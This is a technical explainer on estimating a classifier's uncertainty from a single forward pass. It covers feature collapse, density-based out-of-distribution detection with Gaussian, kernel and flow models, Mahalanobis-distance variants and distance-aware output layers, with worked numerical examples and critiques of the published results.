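# Feature density and feature collapse: estimating a neural network's uncertainty from a single forward pass

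## Uncertainty from a single forward pass

Deterministic uncertainty methods estimate how uncertain a neural network's prediction is, using one network with fixed weights and a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers). Postels, Segu and colleagues named these methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). Most of them give an input a high uncertainty score if the network's internal representation of it lies far from those of the training data, or in a region where training data are sparse.

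Estimating uncertainty from a single forward pass is attractive because it takes less computation than the usual alternative, which is to train several networks and compare their predictions. The main weakness is that a network can map an unfamiliar input to almost the same representation as a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse, and where it happens, no measurement on the representation can distinguish the two inputs.

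### A classifier and its two kinds of uncertainty

The standard setting is image classification. A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor f, which is everything before the output layer, turns an input x into a vector of numbers z = f(x), its features; the space of such vectors is the feature space. The softmax layer then computes a score for each class c from the features and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

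p(c | x) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · z + b_k)

The network learns the weights w_c and offsets b_c during training. The simplest uncertainty score is the softmax entropy, −Σ_c p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x), which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero bits if one class has all the probability, one bit if two classes share it equally, and about 3.3 bits if ten classes do.

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes both for a single input x. Epistemic uncertainty is high if x is new, and it falls once the model has trained on x. Aleatoric uncertainty is high if labelling x repeatedly would produce different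 labels.

Mukhoti and colleagues made a dataset called Dirty-MNIST by adding ambiguous digits with several plausible labels to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 has high aleatoric uncertainty, no matter how many digits the network has trained on. The scrawl is in-distribution, but a picture of a shoe from the clothing collection Fashion-MNIST is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The shoe should get high epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues consider its aleatoric uncertainty undefined, because a source of digits that never produces shoes doesn't determine label probabilities for them.

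The experiments repeatedly report AUROC and expected calibration error. AUROC is the probability that an uncertainty score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In OOD detection the positive cases are the OOD inputs, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The expected calibration error evaluates the class probabilities. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. If a network is 90% confident on a hundred images and right on eighty of them, that bin has a gap of ten points. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour on shifted data.

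### What an ensemble adds

The benchmark for single-pass estimates is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. A deep ensemble trains M networks separately from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but add that their advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. An ensemble needs M times the computation, memory and storage of one network. Five members is common, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

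An ensemble also makes it possible to split its total uncertainty in two. Write D for the training data and ω for the weights of one member. Then

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; ω | x, D] + E_ω[ H[Y | x, ω] ]

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The last term is the expected entropy, the average of the members' own softmax entropies, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The middle term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty. In practice, one computes the mutual information by subtracting the expected entropy from the predictive entropy. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that this difference is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023)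 shows that it also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's average, so it measures how much the members disagree.

Two members and two classes are enough to see it work. All entropies below are in bits.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
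|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The averaged prediction is the same in every row, so predictive entropy cannot distinguish them. In the first row, each member's prediction is split about evenly between classes, as it should be for the ambiguous digit. In the second, each member gives a nearly certain prediction, but the predicted classes differ between members, which is the pattern we want for the shoe.

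*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts that the identity is correct but doubts that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One objection, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. The first row of the table shows how that can happen, since two members that answer 50/50 because neither has learned anything about the input also get a mutual information of zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, add that the common methods leave out bias in the model, and so overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

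*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as mutual information and as whatever more training data would reduce, if the additional data come from the same distribution. Suppose inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training example is at 0, where labels are fair coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect on anything at 0. The uncertainty about the label at 1 is then one bit, all of it mutual information. More examples from the training distribution would not reduce it, but observing a single label at 1 would remove it. The definition that Mukhoti and colleagues use seems to avoid this problem, because it is based on the effect of adding x itself to the training set.

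Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can differ from the mutual information it is supposed to estimate. When a model fits a fixed training set exactly, which Young considers the case closest to an ordinary deep ensemble, the spread between members is noise from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. Researchers routinely judge single-pass methods against ensembles. Matching an ensemble is good evidence that a method is useful in practice but, given Young's result, weaker evidence that its score measures epistemic uncertainty.

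### Why softmax entropy is not enough

A single network's softmax entropy is not enough on its own, because it corresponds to the expected-entropy term in the split above. It measures ambiguity, and on unfamiliar inputs its value depends on how that particular network extrapolates.

Mukhoti and colleagues turn this into a proposition. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ such that the ensemble's mutual information is higher for x₁ by more than δ, while their predictive entropies differ by at most ε. Then some members of the ensemble satisfy

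H[Y₁ | x₁, ω] < H[Y₂ | x₂, ω] − (δ − ε)

The proof uses the fact that the two totals are nearly equal. Since x₁ has the larger epistemic part, its expected entropy must be smaller, by more than δ − ε. Expected entropy is an average over the members, so at least some members must also give x₁ an entropy that much smaller. Each of those members is an ordinary trained classifier, so anyone who trains a single network might get one whose softmax entropy ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. If x₁ is the input in the table's second row and x₂ the one in its first, both members get the order wrong, with 0.08 bits for the unfamiliar input and 1.00 for the ambiguous one.

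The proposition guarantees that x₁ has a lower softmax entropy in some member only if δ is at least as large as ε. Otherwise, x₁ could have the higher entropy in every member. The two inputs must also have similar predictive entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues summarise the proposition as if higher mutual information alone guaranteed a lower softmax entropy in some member, which is too strong. For example, if both members answer 99/1 for a clean digit and the third row of the table describes an unusual one, the unusual digit has more mutual information and also the higher softmax entropy in both members. The proposition also shows only that the share of members that go wrong is above zero, not how large it is.

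So the danger is confusing unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones, and a benchmark with few ambiguous images will mostly hide this problem. The published results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a curated set of small photographs in ten classes, Mukhoti and colleagues found that the softmax entropy of a plain network separated the test images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with an AUROC of 94.4%. With Dirty-MNIST as the familiar data and Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar data, softmax entropy reached only about 84% for each of three architectures, even though clothing looks very different from digits.

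Two of their other experiments show the mechanism directly. In one, they trained five networks on one-dimensional data with mixed labels around −4 and 4 and no data between −2 and 2. All five had high softmax entropy at the mixed points. In the gap, their entropies ranged from low to high, and the ensemble's mutual information was high only there. In the other experiment, they trained thirty networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the distributions of softmax entropy on SVHN differed considerably between networks. Young's objection does not apply to this second finding, because it does not rely on ensembles as a standard of truth. Since the thirty networks had the same training data, a score that varies this much between them cannot reliably measure what the data lack.

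The confusion causes problems in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues set up a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clean one and used each method to select five examples at a time, up to 300. With softmax entropy, the classifier never got beyond about 50% accuracy. An ensemble's mutual information did significantly better, and also did better than the same ensemble's predictive entropy.

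Ensembles can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, because disagreement reveals uncertainty only if the members extrapolate differently. On Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, the predictive entropy of a three-network ensemble was high only along the boundary between the classes and low far from all the data, just like the softmax entropy of one network. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the data, which leads every member to extrapolate in the same way.

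### The argument for one network

The alternative is to ignore the softmax probabilities and look at where the input's features lie relative to the training features. The following argument for doing so comes from Mukhoti and colleagues, who drew partly on earlier single-pass methods.

1. Epistemic uncertainty should grow as inputs move away from the training data.
2. Distance from the training features, or the density of training features around the new input's features, measures this.
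3. It does so only if the features have not collapsed.
4. A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor, one that keeps the stretching and shrinking of distances between inputs within fixed bounds, does not collapse.
5. Spectral normalisation (rescaling each weight matrix to limit how far it can stretch a vector) makes the extractor bi-Lipschitz when combined with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.
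6. So one network suffices.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a density model to the training features for its epistemic score and uses the softmax entropy of the same network as its aleatoric score. The density has to be checked first, because the softmax entropy distinguishes clear inputs from ambiguous ones only when the density is high. Low density means that the input is unfamiliar and that neither the prediction nor its softmax entropy is reliable.

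The first premise does not hold for every model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists as misleading the common claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. A model's uncertainty depends on its assumptions as well as its data. Someone who has good reason to think that a relationship is a straight line can extrapolate a long way with little doubt. The premise is best read as a policy for models without such well-founded assumptions, which probably include most image classifiers. It also doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two images.

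Mukhoti and colleagues argue for the second premise from their definition of epistemic uncertainty, which requires the uncertainty at x to fall when x joins the training set. Adding x also raises the density at x, so they take low density as a stand-in for high uncertainty. Density therefore has one property that a measure of epistemic uncertainty needs, but so do many other quantities, including distance in pixel space, and the argument doesn't establish which of them is right. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for different quantities, defined by density, information or variance.

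The third premise also does not fully support the conclusion, because it makes the absence of collapse a necessary condition and the conclusion needs a sufficient one. An OOD input could have features distinct from those of familiar inputs and still land where the fitted density is high, for instance because the density model has a poor shape. Mukhoti and colleagues note in a footnote that the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap for reasons other than collapse. The fifth premise is also inexact, since *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes the resulting feature map as only "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

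Whether a single network is enough depends on what it is used for. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the feature-based methods as equal to deep ensembles at OOD detection. They also note that when several quite different solutions fit the same training data, a single network cannot represent the resulting uncertainty, because it is only one of those solutions.

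## Fitting a density to learned features

Estimating the density of a trained classifier's features takes only one more pass over the training set and does not change the network's weights. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method by Mukhoti and colleagues, does this with Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), which fits a single Gaussian to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance matrix.

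### From training features to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features z = f(x). DDU takes them from the last convolutional layer.
2. For each class y, compute the mean μ_y of the features, their covariance matrix Σ_y, and the prior q(y), which is the share of training images in that class.
3. For a new input, compute the feature density q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y), where q(z | y) is the Gaussian with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y.
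4. Compare q(z) with a threshold. If it is lower, treat the input as OOD and disregard the predicted class.
5. If it is higher, accept the prediction and read the softmax entropy.

In d dimensions, the log-density of one class is

log q(z | y) = −½ (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (z − μ_y) − ½ log det Σ_y − (d/2) log 2π

The product in the first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from the class mean in units of the class's spread in each direction. The determinant in the second term is larger for classes with more spread. This lowers their density at any given Mahalanobis distance, because the same total probability covers more space.

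The threshold is computed from the training set alone, so setting it requires no OOD examples. Mukhoti and colleagues write that they count a point as OOD if its density is below the 99% quantile. Taken literally, this would reject 99% of the training data, so they presumably mean the value that 99% of training images exceed. Their pseudo-code has a similar mistake, since it stores the log-density as epistemic uncertainty and rejects inputs above the threshold instead of below it. With both mistakes corrected, 1% of the training images count as OOD. The share is probably larger for new images from the same distribution, because both the network and the Gaussians were fitted to the training images.

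The same procedure applies to semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. Mukhoti and colleagues found that two distant pixels of the same class had much more similar features than pixels of different classes. They therefore treated each pixel as a data point and fitted one Gaussian per class, regardless of position. A forward pass took 264 milliseconds, about the same as the plain network (275) and much less than an ensemble of three (876).

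### A worked example

Suppose that a network has two features and two equally common classes. The features of each class follow a Gaussian with unit variance in both directions, one centred at (0, 0) and the other at (4, 0). The density is then

q(z) = (1/4π) [exp(−|z|²/2) + exp(−|z − (4, 0)|²/2)]

and the share of each term in the sum is the probability of that class. With these Gaussians, a softmax layer with the right weights gives exactly the same probabilities.

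| Test point | Feature density | Log-density | Class probabilities (%) | Class entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.080 | −2.5 | 99.97 / 0.03 | 0.004 |
| (2, 0) | 0.022 | −3.8 | 50 / 50 | 1.000 |
| (−6, 0) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20.5 | almost exactly 100 / 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The point (−6, 0) has the lowest entropy of the three because it is furthest from the boundary between the classes. A reasonable threshold for density is 0.0008, since about 1% of the training points would fall below it. The density at the ambiguous point (2, 0) is well above this threshold, while the density at (−6, 0) is below it by a factor of more than 600,000.

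Density alone is not enough either. The point (−1.6, 0) has about the same density as (2, 0) but clearly belongs to the first class. Mukhoti and colleagues observed a similar overlap in density between clear and ambiguous digits, so DDU needs both scores.

The example also shows when the separation fails. If we move the second centre to (8, 0), the point halfway between the classes has a density of about 0.00005, which is below the threshold, so the procedure rejects it as unfamiliar without checking its entropy. This is defensible, since such points would be very rare in the training data, but it means that DDU can recognise ambiguity only where the fitted density between classes is above the threshold. Dirty-MNIST suits the method in this respect because half of its training images are ambiguous digits.

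### The earlier detector of Lee and colleagues

DDU is a simplified version of the detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018). That detector, designed to work with any pre-trained softmax classifier, also fits one Gaussian per class, but all classes share one covariance matrix. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this matrix is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, and not the covariance of the whole dataset, which would also include the distances between the class means.

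Their algorithm uses several layers of the network. For each layer, it finds the class mean with the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance D(x) and then changes the image slightly:

x̂ = x − ε sign(∇_x D(x))

This moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance. The change helps if familiar images move closer to their class than unfamiliar ones do. The layer's score is minus the distance from the changed image to its nearest class. A logistic regression sets the weights for summing the layers' scores. Mukhoti and colleagues note that the reported results depended on tuning with held-out OOD data. The full method needs a gradient and another forward pass for each layer, so it isn't really a single-pass method.

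Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that Lee's group needed these additions because they put no constraint on the feature space. DDU drops all three (the image change, the extra layers and the OOD data) and still matches deep ensembles on several benchmarks. It also gives each class its own covariance matrix. In Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison, separate matrices gave a significantly higher AUROC than a single shared matrix in every case except when SVHN was the OOD data.

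Lee's group tested the Gaussian assumption by using the Mahalanobis distance to classify images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that this worked as well as softmax or better, and presents this as support for the assumption. The support is weak, because good classification requires only that the class means lie far enough apart. OOD detection depends on the shape of the distribution far from those means, and classification accuracy gives almost no information about that shape.

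### Too few images for a covariance matrix

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes with 500 training images each, while Wide-ResNet-28-10, one of the networks in the DDU experiments, has 640 features. The covariance estimate for a class is computed from the deviations of its 500 feature vectors from their mean. These deviations sum to zero, so they span at most 499 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 141, the estimated variance is exactly zero.

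Such a matrix has no inverse and a determinant of zero, so the log-density, which uses the inverse and the log of the determinant, is undefined. The fitted Gaussian is a flat sheet in feature space, with infinite density on the sheet and zero density elsewhere. A new image of the same class will almost certainly lie off the sheet. The same problem occurs with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, because the network has 2,048 features and each class has only about 1,300 images.

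Sharing one covariance matrix across the classes solves this. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) justifies sharing by noting that CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images across all classes, which is plenty for 640 dimensions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) adds that a shared matrix has the same determinant for every class, so the Mahalanobis distance alone is an adequate score. With separate matrices, the score has to be the full log-density. The drawback of sharing is that it assumes every class has the same shape.

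Another fix is to add a small constant ε to the variance in every direction, which makes any covariance matrix invertible. The score then depends heavily on ε. If an image deviates by 0.1 along one of the empty directions, its log-density falls by 0.1²/(2ε), which is 50 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 5,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. One can also project the features onto fewer directions than there are images per class, but this may discard the directions in which OOD inputs would stand out. DDU's algorithm as printed includes none of these fixes, so anyone who runs it on CIFAR-100 has to choose one.

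The problem probably also affects one of the checks that Mukhoti and colleagues offer as evidence that density measures epistemic uncertainty. They trained a ResNet-18 on growing parts of Dirty-MNIST and recorded the average log-density of the test set:

| Share of Dirty-MNIST | Training images per class (approx.) | Average test log-density |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2% | 240 | −7.9 × 10¹³ |
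| 10% | 1,200 | −1,279 |

The change is in the expected direction, since more training data should make the test digits more familiar. But the first two rows have too few images to give an invertible covariance matrix for a ResNet-18's 512 features, while the third has enough. This probably explains most of the jump of more than ten orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, where even the smallest subset had 500 images per class, the average rose more gradually, from −1,715 with 10% of the data to −325 with all of it.

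Mukhoti and colleagues also report that low density correlates with an ensemble's mutual information, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. But they computed each correlation from only three averages, one per training-set size, so it shows little more than that both quantities change in the expected direction as the training set grows.

### Why DDU keeps the softmax layer

A fitted GDA model also gives class probabilities, as the worked example showed, so it may seem that one could do without the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this because of what they call an objective mismatch. For a training image with features z and label y,

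log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

The first term on the right is large for a good classifier, and the second is large for a good density model. GDA maximises the average of their sum, and at that maximum the slopes of the two terms cancel. Unless both slopes are zero, a small change to the model can improve one term only by making the other worse. A softmax layer can therefore be the better classifier, because it is trained only on the first term, and a mixture of Gaussians that ignores the labels can likewise be the better density model.

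They illustrated this with three classes in two dimensions and 4% wrong labels. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Fitted to | Label score | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given features | 0.179 | 5.30 |
| Labels and features together (GDA) | 0.217 | 4.76 |
| Features only | – | 4.71 |

GDA is almost as good a density model as the mixture that ignores labels, but it falls further short as a classifier. It gave very low entropy for one ambiguous point between the classes, where the model in the first row gave high entropy.

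In a real network tested on CIFAR-10, GDA was almost as accurate as the softmax layer, classifying 95.86% of test images correctly compared with 95.98%, although Mukhoti and colleagues describe its accuracy as much worse. They say the same of its calibration, which did differ clearly, with an error of 4.13 points for GDA and 2.29 for softmax. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, reduced the softmax error to 0.85 in their main results. They don't report a similar correction for GDA, so part of the gap might be easy to remove.

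The mismatch arises when the assumed shape of the density is wrong. Their explanation, that one model can be optimal for both purposes only if the classes are perfectly separated, also needs a correction. In the worked example the classes overlap, yet the same two Gaussians give both the right density and the right class probabilities, because the features really are Gaussian. Label noise makes the assumed shape wrong because some of the points with a given label then come from other classes' clusters, and a single Gaussian has to stretch to cover them.

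### Other density models

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, avoid the Gaussian assumption with a kernel estimate. They place a small bump K_h of width h at the features of every training image. The estimated probability of a class at z is the share of the total bump height there that comes from images of that class:

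p̂(c | z) = Σ_i 1[y_i = c] K_h(z − z_i) / Σ_i K_h(z − z_i)

Their method, NUQ, derives its uncertainty scores from the probability that this classifier is wrong. Take two classes, and let η be the true probability of one of them at z. Even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), which is the aleatoric part. Using an estimate η̂ in place of η adds at most 2|η̂ − η|. With many training points, the error η̂ − η is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance Cη(1 − η)/(N p(z)). Here N is the number of training points, p(z) is their density at z, and C depends on the kernel. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives the epistemic score

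U_e(z) = 2 √(2/π) √(C η(1 − η) / (N p(z)))

The score doubles if the density falls to a quarter, but it also depends on how mixed the labels are. With the exact values from the worked example, √(η(1 − η)/p) is 3.4 at (2, 0), 0.06 at (0, 0) and 0.003 at (−6, 0). The unfamiliar point, (−6, 0), gets the lowest epistemic uncertainty of the three because the training data around it belong almost entirely to one class. Further left, the score exceeds that of the ambiguous point only beyond about (−9.6, 0). The normal approximation assumes many training points near z, so it is least reliable for the inputs that an OOD detector is supposed to find.

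NUQ still did well in experiments. On CIFAR-100, Kotelevskii and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture for p(z), and NUQ and DDU were within 0.3 points of each other on all three OOD datasets. On ImageNet they used a kernel density, and NUQ did much better, with AUROCs of 99.5% and 82.4% against DDU's 80.1% and 74.1%. One OOD set contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and the other contains classes not in ImageNet, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which results belong to which set. Kotelevskii and colleagues attribute the gain to the more complicated structure of ImageNet features, which a kernel density can fit more closely than Gaussians can. The choice of features may also have contributed, since NUQ uses the class scores by default and DDU uses an earlier layer.

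The kernel estimate also needs less data per class. On Two Moons with 2,000 points, the two methods gave similar results. With 200 points, DDU's scores became very rough and missed the unreliable area between the crescents. Kotelevskii and colleagues saw DDU fail in similar ways on small text datasets.

They also prove that a rule for rejecting inputs by this kind of score becomes optimal as the data grow, but the proof requires h to shrink while N·h^d goes to infinity. In 640 dimensions, h = 0.5 already makes h^d about 10⁻¹⁹³, so the theorem gives no guarantee for realistic datasets. If the method works in such spaces, it is probably because real features vary mainly along far fewer directions.

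A normalising flow is another way to model the density. It is an invertible network g that learns to turn the features into draws from a standard Gaussian. The density then follows from the rule for changing variables:

log q(z) = log N(g(z); 0, I) + log |det ∂g/∂z|

Posterior Network, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a flow density q(z | c) for each class c to compute α_c = 1 + N_c q(z | c), where N_c is the number of training images in the class. The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. Far from the training features, the densities approach zero, so every α_c approaches one. All sets of class probabilities are then equally likely, which is a natural way to represent knowing nothing about the label.

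Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, object that this approach relies heavily on having a good feature space. Their alternative starts from evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs the Dirichlet parameters directly. On Two Moons, the ordinary evidential method was uncertain mainly along the class boundary and confident far from the data, like softmax. Yoon and Kim therefore fit a GDA to the features and rescale the log-density to a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 corresponds to the lowest value in the training set and 1 to the highest. The parameters become

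α_c = exp(s · score_c)

where score_c is the network's score for class c before any normalisation. With s = 1, the expected class probabilities are those of a softmax. With s = 0, every class gets the same probability. If the training log-densities in the worked example ranged from −9.4 to −2.5, s would be 1 at (0, 0), 0.81 at (2, 0) and 0 at (−6, 0).

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, their method reached an area under the precision–recall curve (another measure of ranking, with a maximum of 100%) of 85.5%. Ordinary evidential learning reached 79.1% and Posterior Network 77.7%. Posterior Network's more flexible density model therefore did worse here than simple Gaussians, although the two methods also train the network differently.

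A drawback of this design is that an unfamiliar input now gets evenly spread class probabilities, just as an ambiguous one does. Telling them apart requires checking the sum of the α values, and this fails for an ambiguous input whose class scores are all close to zero. Yoon and Kim also prove that their uncertainty increases with distance in the input space, but the proof assumes a network with residual blocks, and the VGG-16 network in their CIFAR-10 experiments has none.

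### Does low density mean unfamiliar?

All these methods assume that an unfamiliar input has a low feature density. Le Lan and Dinh challenged this assumption in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). Their objection applies even if the density model is exactly right, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If an invertible map turns z into u, the density at u equals the density at z divided by the factor by which the map stretches volume at z. A map that stretches some regions more than others can therefore change which inputs have low density.

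If a feature z has a standard normal distribution, its density at z = 0 is about 66 million times its density at z = −6. The share u of the distribution that lies below z is uniform between 0 and 1, so in terms of u both points have the same density. A network could use u as its feature and convert it back to z just before the output layer without changing any prediction, so the labels do not determine which coordinates are right for measuring familiarity. Linear changes of coordinates do not cause this problem, because they multiply every density by the same factor and leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

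In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model, including normalising flows, on CIFAR-10. The models gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own images. Their explanation for flows was that the two datasets have similar average pixel values but SVHN varies less, so its images lie towards the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution. These models estimated densities over pixels, whereas a classifier's features discard much of the detail in an image. DDU separates the same two datasets well, so the failure does not necessarily carry over to feature density.

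Few samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie near its centre, even though the density is highest there. With unit variance in 640 dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 640, so almost all samples lie between about 23 and 27 standard deviations away. An input whose features matched the class mean would have a log-density about 320 higher than a typical training image, even though no training image has features like that. A threshold that rejects only low densities would always accept this input. One could also reject inputs with unusually high density, but none of the methods above does so. How much this matters in practice depends on where the features of OOD inputs lie and on how many directions the features vary in.

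### Relative distances and normalised features

Ren and colleagues proposed a partial answer in 2021, in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one additional Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

relative distance = min_y [D_y(z) − D_0(z)]

D_y is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class y with a shared covariance matrix, and D_0 is the squared distance to the additional Gaussian. Up to constants, D_y − D_0 is −2 times the logarithm of the ratio of the class density to the additional Gaussian's density. This partly answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. However, someone who changes the coordinates would normally fit new Gaussians, and their ratio can be different.

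The subtraction also removes noise, because the two distances are identical in directions where the class means do not differ, so they cancel. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions, so with 640 features at least 631 directions cancel. For Gaussian features, those 631 directions alone would give the squared distance of familiar inputs a standard deviation of about 36. An OOD input that deviates by five standard deviations in one of the other nine directions adds only about 25, which this variation could easily hide in the ordinary distance. Ren and colleagues found that the subtraction improved detection on image, text and genomics benchmarks with OOD data close to the training data, by up to 15 AUROC points on genomics.

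However, the directions that drop out can also be the ones that show an input is unfamiliar. In the worked example, the additional Gaussian is centred at (2, 0), with variance 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

| Test point | Distance to nearest class (D_y) | Distance to additional Gaussian (D_0) | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
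| (−6, 0) | 36 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| (0, 6) | 36 | 36.8 | −0.8 |

The relative distance still identifies (−6, 0) as OOD. But (0, 6), which is just as far from the nearest class, gets the same score as a point at the class centre. So the relative distance is a good choice if OOD inputs differ from the training data in the features that distinguish the classes, and a poor one otherwise.

Müller and Hein changed the features themselves in *Mahalanobis++*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They noticed that the Mahalanobis distance works much better with some pre-trained ImageNet networks than with others, and they connected this to the lengths of the feature vectors. The lengths vary strongly, which contradicts the assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix. Their fix is to divide each feature vector by its length,

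ẑ = z / ‖z‖

and then to compute the class means, the shared covariance and the distances from ẑ. Across 44 networks with different architectures and pre-training, this improved the Mahalanobis distance consistently and also outperformed other recent detectors.

The result supports Le Lan and Dinh's point that the choice of coordinates matters, since the networks and images stayed the same and only the description of the features changed. However, normalisation discards the length of the feature vector, so z and 10z become identical. The normalised distance therefore cannot detect an OOD input that differs from the training data only in that length.

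## Distance awareness and Gaussian-process output layers

DDU fits its density after training and does not change the network's class probabilities. Another approach replaces the output layer so that the class probabilities move towards uniform as an input's features move away from the training features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known network of this kind, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP).

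They derive the design from a property called distance awareness. A model has this property if some measure u of its predictive uncertainty, such as entropy or variance, is a monotonic function v of the input's distance from the training data:

u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND))

X_IND is the training domain, the region of inputs that the training data come from, and d is the average distance between x and the inputs in that region. The 2020 paper averages squared distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of that paper, averages the distances themselves. Neither paper specifies the metric for the distance between two inputs, beyond saying it should be "suitable".

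### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues argue for distance awareness by treating prediction as a game between the model and nature:

1. A strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest only for the true label probabilities, measures how good a prediction is.
2. Inside the training domain, the model has learned the label probabilities from data.
3. Outside it, the label probabilities can be anything, including whatever makes the model's loss largest.
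4. The model should minimise its expected loss in the worst case.
5. It should therefore keep its learned prediction inside the domain and give every class the same probability outside.

The calibration error would not work as the loss in step 1, because a classifier that outputs the overall class frequencies for every image is perfectly calibrated.

The last step is easy to check for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. If the label turns out to be j, the loss is

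1 − 2p_j + Σ_k p_k²

The loss is largest when the true class is the one with the smallest p_j. The uniform prediction maximizes the smallest probability and minimizes the sum of squared probabilities, so it has the lowest worst-case loss. With ten classes that loss is 0.9, compared with 1.81 for a prediction that puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of scoring rules that also includes the log score.

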